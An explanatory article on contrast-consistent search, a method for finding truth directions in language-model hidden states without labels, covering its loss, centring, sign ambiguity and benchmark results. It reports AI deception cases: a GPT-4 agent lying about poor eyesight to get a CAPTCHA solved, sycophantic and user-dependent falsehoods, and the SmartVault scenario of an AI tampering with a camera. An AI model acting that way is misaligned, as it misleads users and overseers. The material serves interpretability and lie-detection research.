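# Contrast-consistent search: finding truth directions in language models without labels, and why training often fails to find them

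## What problem does contrast-consistent search try to solve?

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a method for getting yes-or-no answers out of a language model without relying on the text it writes or on examples that people have labeled true or false. A language model is a neural network that predicts text. As it processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers, and CCS trains a small classifier on those numbers to give opposite answers to a statement and its negation. Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced the method in December 2022 in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They wanted to find out what a model represents internally as true, which can differ from what it writes.

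### Why the output is not enough

A model first learns to write by imitating human text, which contains mistakes. When a misconception is common, the model predicts the text better by repeating it. Usually, people then rate the model's answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model towards the highly rated ones. This removes the errors that raters notice, but an error they miss gets the same reward as a correct answer, and a persuasive error may get more. Burns and colleagues attribute the problem to the training objective rather than to a lack of ability in the model, so they doubt that making models larger will fix it.

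*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes two cases in which a model apparently had better information than it gave out. In one, assistants produced more falsehoods when the prompt included the biography of a less-educated user. In the other, an agent built on GPT-4 got a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it by claiming to have poor eyesight, after writing in its private notes that it should not reveal that it was a robot. Those notes are evidence of the deception, but the user in the first case sees only one conversation and has no comparable evidence. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) measures this kind of mismatch on yes-or-no questions about cause and effect as the accuracy of a simple readout from inside the model minus the accuracy of the model's own "Yes" or "No".

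One could train such a readout on statements with known answers. That works for "Paris is in France", but nobody could put a statement in a test set if experts still dispute it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give examples such as the claims that Keynesian economics is broadly correct and that climate change will cause a global recession by 2050. A capable model's view would be worth having on questions like these. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) also point out, in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, that labels record what people think they know, and that there is no ground truth for what the model knows.

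### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published a year before CCS, gave this problem its name and its best-known illustration. In its example, an AI runs a vault, the SmartVault, to protect a diamond. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of these might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera while the video still looks perfect. To predict the video correctly after tampering, the AI must in some sense have worked out that the camera was no longer showing the room.

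The natural remedy is to add a "reporter", a part of the network that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there, and to train it on simple scenes where people can be sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The "direct translator" translates the AI's own picture of the situation into human terms. The "human simulator" answers with what a person would conclude from watching the video. Both give the same answers on the simple scenes, so they have the same training error, and the training doesn't determine which one will emerge. On a scene with undetectable tampering, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is still there. The problem gets worse if the people who supply the labels ever make a mistake, because the human simulator copies the mistake and so fits the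 labels better.

ARC described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. For example, the AI might store what occupies each point in space, while a person thinks only in terms like "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". ARC counted a training strategy as a failure if someone could describe one plausible situation, however unlikely, in which it would go wrong.

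Burns and colleagues pursued the same goal under a less strict standard, treating it as an empirical problem on which existing models allowed progress. They replaced human labels with the logical rule that a clear-cut question cannot have both "yes" and "no" as its answer. This removes one pressure towards the human simulator, since there are no human judgements left to copy, but it doesn't push training towards the direct translator. Representing what people would say helps a model predict human text, and what people would say also follows the rule.

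Burns and colleagues state that the approach also requires the model to be able to judge whether the input is true, and to actually do so while processing it. They add that it is unclear when these conditions hold.

### Hidden states, probes and training

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds information from other tokens and transforms the result with a small neural network. The vector for one token after one layer is called a *hidden state*, or activation. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) uses a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as its main test case, and each of that model's hidden states has 8,192 entries.

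In models that process text from left to right, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. Given the prompt "New Orleans is in", the hidden state at "New" cannot reflect the words after it. The model predicts "Louisiana" from the final-layer state at "in", which can draw on the whole prompt. Researchers who want to know how a model has processed a full statement therefore tend to read the hidden state at the last token. Burns and colleagues did this too, using the last layer by default.

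A *linear probe* is a classifier that multiplies each entry of a hidden state by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias. If a hidden state had only two entries, (2, −1), and the probe had weights 1.5 and 0.5 and a bias of −0.5, the total would be 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) − 0.5 = 2. A *sigmoid*, the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any total to a number between 0 and 1. Here σ(2) is about 0.88, which we can read as an 88% probability that the statement is true. A total of 0 gives 0.5, and a total of −2 gives about 0.12.

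Training adjusts the weights to make a measure of error, the *loss*, as small as possible. *Supervised logistic regression* uses correct labels, and its loss on one example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. For the statement above, this loss is about 0.13 if the statement is true and 2.13 if it is false. CCS instead uses a loss that requires only a statement and its negation. Burns and colleagues treat the accuracy of logistic regression as a ceiling for CCS because logistic regression is trained with labels and CCS is not.

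*Gradient descent* lowers a loss in small steps. At each step, it computes how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, then adjusts all the weights a little in the directions that reduce the loss. If the statement in the example is true, raising the first weight from 1.5 to 1.6 raises the probability to 0.90 and cuts the loss to about 0.11.

Because the procedure uses only the local slope, it can stop at a *local minimum*, where every small change increases the loss even though a lower loss exists farther away. For example, the loss for a single weight might have a shallow dip at −1 and a deep one at 3. A run that starts at −2 slides into the shallow dip and stays there, while a run that starts at 4 reaches the deep one. The *seed* is the number that fixes the random starting weights, so two runs with different seeds may differ only in where they begin. The loss in logistic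 regression has no shallow dips of this kind, but the CCS loss isn't guaranteed to be free of them.

Principal component analysis is another tool that needs no labels or random start. It finds the direction in which a cloud of points spreads out most, called the first *principal component*. For the points (−3, 0.1), (−1, −0.1), (1, −0.1) and (3, 0.1), this is the horizontal axis. The second principal component is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first. Using only these two directions reduces hidden states from thousands of dimensions to two, so they can be plotted.

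### What a truth direction is

Marks and Tegmark made such pictures for simple statements, like "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", using two of the larger LLaMA-2 models. True and false statements fell on opposite sides. A *truth direction* is a direction in the space of hidden states along which true and false statements separate. The weights of a linear probe that classifies statements well point along such a direction.

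A model that only predicts text may develop a truth direction because truth helps prediction. A passage that opens with a falsehood, for example, is more likely to contain another. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, built a one-layer toy model to study this. Each training sequence held two claims, which were either both correct or both random. During training a truth direction appeared, and the toy model used it to adjust its confidence in the second claim according to whether the first was correct. A truth direction could emerge even when every training sequence was true.

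People often confuse three claims about truth directions, each of which needs its own evidence. The weakest is that the model's hidden states *separate* true statements from false ones. A stronger claim is that the model *uses* this separation to produce its output. The strongest is that the separation reflects what the model *believes*.

Separation is the easiest to show, but a probe that separates true statements from false ones may be detecting something other than truth. In LLaMA-2-70B, true statements about which country a city is in are mostly also the more probable text (the correlation is 0.85). When the statements are negated with "not", the correlation becomes −0.63, because "France" is still the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in". A probe that detects probable text would therefore do well on the original statements but fail on the negated ones. Herrmann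 and Levinstein report a similar failure from their own earlier work, in which probes that an earlier team had trained on statements without negations fell from over 80% accuracy to between 40% and 60% when negated statements were introduced.

Testing whether a model uses a direction requires intervening on its hidden states. Marks and Tegmark took false statements about Spanish vocabulary, pushed the hidden states along a probe's direction, and measured how far the model moved towards calling the statements true. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model became as confident as it is about true statements. They compared three directions, all trained on statements about cities and their negations. In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from the average false state to the average true state scored 0.85, logistic regression 0.33, and CCS 0.31. Yet all three probes classified the vocabulary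 statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were closer, at 0.81, 0.61 and 0.55 respectively, so part of the gap may be specific to smaller models.

Later work has mostly added evidence that a model may not use the information a probe can read from it. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split a truth probe for a Gemma model into small component features. Of the 100 features most closely aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 that most affected the model's answer of "True" or "False". Deleting features on both lists flipped the answer for 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting an equal number that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes a more extreme case outside the study of truth. A probe on a one-billion-parameter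 model accurately recovered the probabilities that an ideal predictor would assign to the hidden state of a random process, but interventions on the model's activations failed completely. CCS training never involves the model's output, so even a perfectly accurate CCS probe would show that true and false statements can be separated, but not whether the model uses that distinction.

A representation must meet still more requirements to count as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four, each a matter of degree. The representation should be accurate on questions where the model can be expected to know the answer. It should be coherent, so that it does not mark both a sentence and its negation as true. It should be uniform, working in the same way for cities as for arithmetic. And the model should use it. They argue that coherence, the requirement CCS builds on, is too weak by itself, because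 "most Westerners believe this" is about as coherent as "this is true". Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot distinguish truth from what is commonly believed using their own data, which consists of simple, uncontroversial statements. Farquhar and colleagues add that a feature might instead represent the opinion of a character whom the model is simulating. Such a feature would in effect be a version of ARC's human simulator inside the model.

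Evidence is mixed on whether a single direction can capture truth across different kinds of statements. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on one kind of truth, such as definitions or facts about the world, carried over well to other kinds. But the same probes did little better than guessing on sycophantic lies, where a model changes its answer to agree with the user. Their AUROC there was about 0.55. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing.) Training on every kind together did produce one direction that worked for all of them, so the hidden states contained a general direction that the narrower probes had missed. However, steering a smaller Llama model along such a general direction made it slightly worse at favouring correct answers, while most of the narrower directions made it slightly better.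 This test covered only factual questions.

The most direct test of the belief claim uses models whose beliefs researchers can check independently. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) assembled 13 models with hidden beliefs that showed up in their written reasoning and carried over to new tasks. Every detector that used hidden states or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that were only prompted to lie. A judge that read the written reasoning still performed well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the selection of models favoured it because their beliefs had to show in that reasoning. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

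## How does the method work, step by step?

CCS uses a trained language model and a set of yes-or-no questions to train a linear probe that can answer new questions. The language model itself does not change. The tutorial *Discovering Latent Knowledge Without Supervision* applies CCS to a DeBERTa model with about 1.8 billion parameters. The model's hidden states have 1,536 entries, so the probe has only 1,536 weights and a bias.

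### Building the contrast pairs

The first step turns each question into a *contrast pair*, two texts that differ only in the answer. "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One text is true and the other is false, but nobody has to label which is which.

The method works with any two answers that exclude each other. For a film review such as "I loved this movie", Burns and colleagues ask whether the sentiment is positive or negative, then end one text with "positive" and the other with "negative". For news articles, they offer the correct topic and a randomly chosen wrong one, in random order, and end the texts with "choice 1" and "choice 2". Someone has to know the correct topic to write that question, although the probe never receives that label. The pair can also consist of plain statements, such as "Grass is green" and "Grass is not green" (Schouten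 and Bloem, 2025, *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*).

Either answer can come first in the pair. In the film-review data of Burns and colleagues, for instance, the first answer is "negative". In the rest of this section, the "Yes" text means the first text and the "No" text means the second, whatever the actual words are.

Burns and colleagues sampled 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets (500 from the smallest), trained on 60% of them and tested on the rest. They worded each question using several templates, an average of nine per dataset, and by default trained on all the wordings together. A typical training set therefore had about 5,400 contrast pairs made from 600 questions.

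### Reading and centring the hidden states

The language model processes the two texts separately, and CCS takes the hidden state at the last token of each. In a left-to-right model, the hidden states for the two texts can differ only from the answer token onward. Schouten and Bloem tried both the answer token and the full stop after it.

Some of the models Burns and colleagues tested have an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. When they took hidden states from the encoder, they had to put the proposed answer in its input along with the question. Otherwise the encoder would have received the same text for both answers.

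Each question now has two vectors, one from a text ending in "Yes" and one from a text ending in "No". One of these texts is true and the other is false. Only the difference in truth is useful, and mean-centring is meant to remove the difference between "Yes" and "No". It subtracts the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector, and the average "No" vector from every "No" vector.

To illustrate, suppose a hidden state had only two entries. The first is 5 if the answer word is "Yes" and −5 if it is "No". The second is 1 if the text is true and −1 if it is false.

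| Question | "Yes" state | "No" state | "Yes" state, centred | "No" state, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | (5, 1) | (−5, −1) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | (5, −1) | (−5, 1) | (0, −1) | (0, 1) |

Without centring, a probe could put all its weight on the first entry and score every "Yes" text close to 1 and every "No" text close to 0. CCS training rewards those scores because they are confident and add up to one, but the probe would answer "Yes" to everything. The average "Yes" state is (5, 0) and the average "No" state is (−5, 0). Centring subtracts each average from the states in its own group, which sets the first entry to 0 everywhere and leaves only truth for a probe to pick up.

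The example worked because the correct answer was "Yes" for one question and "No" for the other. If it had been "Yes" for both, the truth entry would have been 1 in every "Yes" state and −1 in every "No" state, and centring would have removed the information about truth along with the answer word. A milder imbalance only shifts the truth entry. Burns and colleagues avoided the problem by balancing their datasets so that each answer was correct equally often. Balancing requires labels, however, so someone with questions that nobody can answer cannot check the balance.

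In a real model, the answer word may also affect the hidden state differently from one question to the next, and centring removes only the average effect. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes centring as removing the most salient difference within the pairs, the syntactic one. Farquhar and colleagues describe the removal as partial.

The averages are specific to a set of texts. Burns and colleagues computed them separately for each wording of the questions, and when they applied a probe to a new dataset, they centred that dataset using its own averages. A single question has no useful average, so probing one requires averages from similar questions.

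Most versions of CCS also rescale the states. Burns and colleagues divided them by a number based on their average length, while Farquhar and colleagues divided each entry by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies. Burns and colleagues considered rescaling less essential than centring, but *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS*, an online list of errors in the first code release, argues that it matters a lot once training includes even slight pressure to keep the weights small. Such pressure works against the large weights a probe needs to get confident scores from small hidden states.

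Before training a CCS probe, it makes sense to check that the hidden states contain the answer. The tutorial does this with 100 Amazon product reviews. It subtracts one state in each pair from the other, trains logistic regression on the differences using the true labels, and classifies 92% of the held-out reviews correctly. This is only a rough check, since 92% corresponds to 23 of 25 reviews.

### Scoring a pair and computing the loss

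The probe is p(x) = σ(w·x + b), where x is a centred hidden state, w is the list of weights and b is the bias. The same weights and bias apply to both texts. This gives two scores, p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text, which are supposed to be the probabilities that each text is true. The loss for one pair is

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

and training minimises the average over all pairs.

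The first term is the *consistency loss*. It is zero when the two scores add up to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. Schouten and Bloem show that, because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), the scores add up to one exactly when the totals inside the sigmoid are equal and opposite, such as 2 and −2. The hidden states of the two texts must therefore lie on opposite sides of the probe's boundary and equally far from it. Totals of 3 and −1 would classify the pair just as well, but they give scores of about 0.95 and 0.27 and a consistency loss of about 0.05.

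The second term is the *confidence loss*, the square of the smaller of the two scores. Burns and colleagues added it because a probe that gives every text a score of 0.5 has zero consistency loss. They also interpret the term as imposing the law of excluded middle, under which every statement is either true or false. The confidence loss alone would not be enough either, since a probe could minimise it by scoring every text 0.

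Here is the calculation for three pairs:

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | (0.9 + 0.2 − 1)² = 0.01 | 0.2² = 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | (0.8 + 0.9 − 1)² = 0.49 | 0.8² = 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.5 + 0.5 − 1)² = 0 | 0.5² = 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the first pair, the scores nearly add up to one and one of them is low, so the loss is small. In the second, the probe marks both "Yes" and "No" as probably true, so both terms of the loss are large. In the third, the scores add up to exactly one but don't favour either answer, so the whole loss comes from the confidence term. The average loss over the three pairs is about 0.48, and most of it comes from the second pair.

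The confidence term rewards scores near 0 but not scores near 1. Farquhar and colleagues later used a symmetric version.

### Turning the scores into an answer

After training, p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ are both estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes". Training encourages them to agree but doesn't guarantee it, so Burns and colleagues average them and predict "Yes" if the average is above 0.5. For example, p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2 give (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, so the prediction is "Yes". With p⁺ = 0.8 and p⁻ = 0.9, the average is (0.8 + 0.1)/2 = 0.45, so the prediction is "No".

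Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, point out that the prediction under this rule depends only on the difference between the two centred hidden states, x⁺ and x⁻. The average is above 0.5 exactly when p⁺ is greater than p⁻. Both scores use the same weights w and the same bias, so the bias cancels out, and p⁺ is greater than p⁻ exactly when w·(x⁺ − x⁻) is greater than 0.

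A probe can therefore give the right answer even when its scores make no sense as probabilities. The scores (0.8, 0.9) break the consistency rule badly, but the prediction is still right if the correct answer is "No". Fabien Roger's 2023 blog post *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reports that, on test questions, the probes often scored both texts high or both low but usually gave the true one the higher score.

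It also means that the true texts don't have to lie on one side of a boundary and the false texts on the other. For example, Fry and colleagues plotted hidden states from a small T5 model on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The line where the CCS probe's score was 0.5 did not cleanly separate true texts from false ones.

When a set of questions is centred on its own averages, the differences x⁺ − x⁻ average to zero, so CCS answers "Yes" to a question when its difference lies further along the probe's direction than the set's average. CCS therefore cannot answer "Yes" to every question in the set, even if "Yes" is always correct.

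Fry and colleagues recommend that researchers stop treating the scores as probabilities. Using BoolQ again, they trained probes on the encoder and decoder of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model. The encoder probe's scores looked much more confident than the decoder probe's, which clustered around 0.5, yet the encoder probe was right on 52% of the test questions and the decoder probe on 98%. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) applied the same steps to 16 models, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They also caution that the scores are not probabilities in the classical sense, because nothing forces them to add up to one across contradictory statements.

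### Deciding which end means "true"

Swapping the scores (0.9, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.9) changes neither their sum nor the smaller of the two, so the loss is still 0.05, but the prediction changes from "Yes" to "No". The same is true for every pair, so a probe that marks true statements as true has the same loss as one that marks them all as false. This problem is called the *sign ambiguity*.

In the two-entry example, a probe with weights (0, 2) and no bias scores every true text 0.88 and every false text 0.12, giving a loss of 0.014. With weights (0, −2), the scores are swapped but the loss is the same. The random start determines which of the two probes training produces.

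Reversing the signs of a probe's weights and bias turns each score p into 1 − p. With real hidden states, this doesn't exactly swap the two scores, because they rarely sum to exactly 1. For example, (0.9, 0.2) becomes (0.1, 0.8), and the loss falls from 0.05 to 0.02. It falls because the confidence term is smaller when the lower score is closer to 0, regardless of which answer is true. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the reversal doesn't change their symmetric version of the loss.

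In their experiments, Burns and colleagues used the test labels to choose the sign. They computed the accuracy with each sign and reported the higher figure, so a probe that got 30% of the answers right counted as 70% accurate. They described this as a simplification for evaluation.

Roger notes that the procedure extracts one bit of information from the test labels. This barely helps pure guessing. On a test set of 400 questions, flipping a coin for each answer and then keeping the better of the two readings gives an expected accuracy of about 52%. The procedure helps more when a probe's direction happens to be correlated with truth, because either a positive or a negative correlation raises the accuracy of the better reading. Fry and colleagues found that probes with random weights and no training averaged 64% accuracy. The usual 50% baseline is therefore too low for CCS, and Roger recommends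 comparing it with untrained probes instead.

Choosing the sign separately for each test set could also hide a failure. Suppose a probe gives high scores to true statements about films and to false statements about geography. If researchers use labels to choose the sign for each topic, the probe looks accurate on both, but they couldn't rely on it for a third topic without labels for that topic too.

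The concession may be small in practice. If a probe works the same way on easy and hard questions, a few easy questions with known answers would be enough to determine the probe's sign for all of them. But that condition is hard to verify on the questions that matter most, because their answers are unknown.

Burns and colleagues also describe a way to fix the sign without labels, using compound sentences. Suppose the probe puts "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain" in opposite groups. If the groups correspond to true and false, one statement is true and the other is false, although we don't yet know which. Joining them with "and" therefore gives a false sentence, and joining them with "or" gives a true one. The false group is the one where the probe puts the "and" sentence.

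Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang (2023), in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, used this kind of logic to make CCS fully unsupervised. It only works if the language model can handle conjunctions and the probe still works on longer sentences. The second condition is doubtful, because *CCS on Compound Sentences*, a blog post based on about 500 evaluations, found that probes trained on simple sentences were unlikely to carry over to compound ones in Llama 2 70B. There was some transfer in Llama 3 70B. Still, the sign is a single yes-or-no choice that can be made by majority vote over many compound sentences. A probe that is right on 55% of them would usually be enough, but one that is systematically wrong on them would give the wrong sign.

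The software package *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025) avoids the sign ambiguity with Platt scaling, which multiplies a classifier's output by one number and adds another before applying the sigmoid. A negative multiplier reverses the sign. Platt scaling ordinarily learns both numbers from labelled examples, and in that form it is supervised.

### The original training recipe

Burns and colleagues start each run from a random weight vector with norm 1. This vector includes the bias, which they treat as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. This initialisation is called weird in the list of bugs, but it probably makes little difference, because a typical entry in such a vector with 1,537 entries is about 0.03, so the bias starts close to zero.

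The optimiser is AdamW, a form of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight. It also shrinks all the weights slightly at every step (weight decay). The learning rate, which sets the overall size of the steps, is 0.01, and Roger notes that the weight decay is AdamW's default of 0.01. Training lasts 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. In the tutorial's code, which comes largely from the original repository, each step uses all the pairs at once, so 1,000 epochs means 1,000 steps.

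Burns and colleagues repeat this ten times from different random starts and keep the run with the lowest loss. In outline, the whole procedure is:

```
for each question i:
    X_yes[i] = last-token hidden state of question i + first answer
    X_no[i]  = last-token hidden state of question i + second answer

X_yes = X_yes - mean(X_yes)
X_no  = X_no  - mean(X_no)
rescale X_yes and X_no

repeat 10 times:
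    w, b = random vector of length 1
    repeat 1,000 times:
        p_yes = sigmoid(X_yes · w + b)
        p_no  = sigmoid(X_no  · w + b)
        loss  = mean((p_yes + p_no - 1)^2 + min(p_yes, p_no)^2)
        update w, b with AdamW (learning rate 0.01)
keep the w, b with the lowest final loss

for each new pair, centred and rescaled in the same way:
    score = (p_yes + 1 - p_no) / 2
    group = A if score > 0.5, otherwise B
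decide separately whether group A means "yes" or "no"
```

Choosing among the ten runs takes no labels, but the published accuracies describe only the selected run and leave out how much the other nine differed from it. To assess how robust the method was, Farquhar and colleagues reported all 50 of their runs for each setting. They kept AdamW and the 1,000 epochs but switched off weight decay, and they lowered the learning rate to 0.001 for their largest model. Laurito and colleagues' enhanced version replaces Adam with LBFGS, an optimiser that also estimates the curvature of the loss, and they report that it speeds up training.

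Anyone trying to reproduce the original results will find two versions of the code, a public repository and a separate archive used for the published experiments. Roger found major bugs in both and advises against using either. According to the list of bugs, the public repository initially lacked the sigmoid in its linear probe, and an indentation error affected its training loop. Those two errors don't necessarily affect the published results, which came from the archive. However, the list also says that the code for the experiments centred and rescaled the hidden states before it separated the training questions from the test questions, so the test questions helped to determine the averages. This leaked no labels, but it meant the test set was not entirely new to the procedure.

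## How accurate is it, and how much of the accuracy comes from its loss?

In the original test, CCS was right on 71.2% of questions on average, 4 points better than the models' own answers and 12.5 points worse than probes trained with labels. Two simpler methods that used the same contrast pairs came within about a point of CCS, so the pairs, rather than the loss, may account for much of its accuracy.

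### The original test

Burns and colleagues tested six models from 2019 to 2021. RoBERTa and DeBERTa have only an encoder, GPT-J reads from left to right, and T5, UnifiedQA and T0 have both an encoder and a decoder. The ten datasets covered the sentiment of reviews, the topics of articles, whether one sentence follows from another, story endings, questions about a passage, and common sense. Each dataset was balanced, and 60% of its questions were used for training and 40% for testing.

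Burns and colleagues mainly compared CCS with *zero-shot* answers, where a model gets a question without worked examples and the answer it gives the higher probability counts as its choice. Models often favour one answer whatever the question, so the team also calibrated the zero-shot answers by shifting the threshold until half the predictions fell on each side. Because RoBERTa and DeBERTa cannot easily answer questions this way, the team first trained both to judge whether one sentence implies another and used those judgements as their answers. CCS ran on the same retrained versions.

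The table gives accuracy in percent. The mean excludes T0 because its developers trained it on nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test questions.

| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | T0 | Mean without T0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 60.1 | 68.6 | 53.2 | 55.4 | 76.8 | 87.9 | 62.8 |
| Calibrated zero-shot | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 90.5 | 67.2 |
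| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 77.6 | 71.2 |
| CCS, trained on all datasets at once | 60.1 | 77.1 | 62.1 | 72.7 | 84.8 | 84.8 | 71.5 |
| Top-component method | 65.7 | 77.0 | 60.8 | 68.3 | 78.8 | 65.3 | 70.1 |
| Bimodal search | 63.6 | 77.9 | 61.9 | 67.4 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 70.2 |
| Logistic regression (uses labels) | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 90.5 | 83.7 |

Most of CCS's 4-point advantage over calibrated zero-shot comes from T5, where CCS was 12.7 points better. It was 5.7 points better on GPT-J, about 2 points better on DeBERTa and UnifiedQA, and 2.2 points worse on RoBERTa. Without T5, the average advantage is 1.9 points. Burns and colleagues also used the test labels to choose the sign of each probe, which gave CCS some help that zero-shot didn't get.

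CCS was least accurate on RoBERTa (62.1%) and GPT-J (61.7%). Logistic regression reached 79.8% and 78.1% on the same hidden states, so both models had a direction that separated right from wrong answers fairly well, but CCS mostly failed to find it.

Burns and colleagues put the standard error of their averages at no more than 0.8 points, based on 3,800 distinct test questions, so an advantage of 4 points is unlikely to come from luck in the choice of questions. The standard error doesn't account for the choice of models and datasets, though, and the dominance of T5 suggests that this choice matters more.

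CCS was also less sensitive to wording than calibrated zero-shot. When the researchers rephrased the questions, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot.

Burns and colleagues also tested whether CCS merely recovers what a model's output already contains. They used DeBERTa without the extra training and put the proposed sentiment in the middle of the text, so that the output at the last token was unlikely to reflect it. On Amazon reviews, CCS still got 93.7% right, while a classifier based on the outputs got 71.6%. CCS also kept its accuracy on UnifiedQA when misleading text before the question made the model's own answers less accurate.

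### Transfer and very small training sets

A probe could do well on one dataset by picking up a quirk in it. To check, Burns and colleagues trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on all the others. Probes trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on other datasets, slightly more than the 71.2% CCS averaged when trained and tested on the same dataset. The answer words changed between datasets, such as from "positive" and "negative" to "Yes" and "No", so the probes cannot have relied on particular words. Burns and colleagues suggest that reviews work well for training because right and wrong answers differ more sharply in the hidden states when the task is easy.

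Fabien Roger's *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reports a stricter version of this test, in which one probe trained on all the datasets together was about as accurate as separate probes for each. The shared probe reached 92% on UnifiedQA. The test included only datasets on which logistic regression got at least 90%, so it shows that CCS can find a shared direction for tasks the model handles well, but not whether it can do so for harder tasks.

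CCS also needs little data. Burns and colleagues trained it on 1, 2, 4 or more contrast pairs, drawing 32 samples of each size and testing on every wording. Accuracy rose with more pairs but was often good with only a few. One pair was enough on some datasets, though results varied widely between datasets. The training pairs all used the wording with the best zero-shot accuracy, and picking that wording requires labels.

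The single-pair result is hard to explain with the consistency rule. For one pair, consistency requires only that the two totals inside the sigmoid add up to zero. A probe with 1,536 weights can satisfy that one equation in infinitely many ways, nearly all unrelated to truth. If training still lands near a truth direction, truth must already stand out in the difference between the two hidden states. Burns and colleagues similarly conclude that the direction may be relatively easy to find.

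### Simpler methods on the same pairs

If truth stands out that much, a method with no consistency rule should find it too. Burns and colleagues tried two.

The *top-component method* (CRC-TPC) subtracts the centred "No" state from the centred "Yes" state for every question and computes the first principal component of these differences. It then splits the questions by whether their differences fall above or below zero along that component. The subtraction cancels whatever the two texts have in common, leaving mainly the difference in truth. This difference points one way when "Yes" is correct and the opposite way when "No" is, which spreads the questions out, and the first principal component is the direction of greatest spread.

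The *bimodal search* (CRC-BSS) looks for a direction along which the differences form two tight groups, one on each side of zero. It adds the variances of the two groups, divides by the variance of all the differences, and picks the direction with the smallest ratio. Differences of −3, −2, 2 and 3 give a ratio of 0.08, while the more evenly spaced −3, −1, 1 and 3 give 0.4. Unlike the top-component method, it doesn't favour a direction just because the differences along it are large.

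The top-component method averaged 70.1% and the bimodal search 70.2%, against 71.2% for CCS. The difference of roughly one point is not much larger than the standard error. Guessing alone gives 50%, and counting only the points above that, the simpler methods have about 95% of the accuracy of CCS. The researcher Scott Emmons argued from these results in May 2023 that most of the accuracy comes from the contrast pairs and that, given the pairs, standard unsupervised methods do about as well as the CCS loss. Experiments by Farquhar and colleagues largely supported this.

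On some models, the gap between the two methods was larger than the average gap. The top-component method was 3.6 points better than CCS on RoBERTa and 12.3 points worse on T0.

There is a mathematical reason for the similarity, which Schouten and Bloem credit to Belrose and colleagues. Let a = w·x⁺ and b = w·x⁻ be the totals for the two texts in a pair, leaving out the bias. Centring makes both average zero over the training set, so the variance that the top-component method maximises is

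Var(a − b) = mean(a²) + mean(b²) − 2 · mean(ab)

The first two terms grow as the totals move away from zero, which corresponds to a more confident probe. The last term adds most when a and b have opposite signs, as they should for a statement and its negation. Maximising the variance therefore rewards roughly the same two properties as the CCS loss.

The two objectives still treat inconsistent pairs differently. The top-component method depends only on the difference between a pair's totals, so it treats totals of 2 and −2 the same as totals of 5 and 1, which also differ by 4. The CCS loss is 0.01 for the first pair and 1.06 for the second, which is inconsistent because the probe scores both texts as probably true.

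Farquhar and colleagues compared the predictions of CCS and the top-component method question by question. If two classifiers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 68% of questions (both are right on 64% and both wrong on 4%). In every case they examined, the two methods agreed more often than they would if their errors were unrelated. Farquhar and colleagues take this as support for Emmons's view that the consistency requirement doesn't do much. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because any two methods that read the same hidden states will tend to fail on the questions the model itself gets wrong. Some extra agreement would therefore appear even if the CCS loss mattered a great deal.

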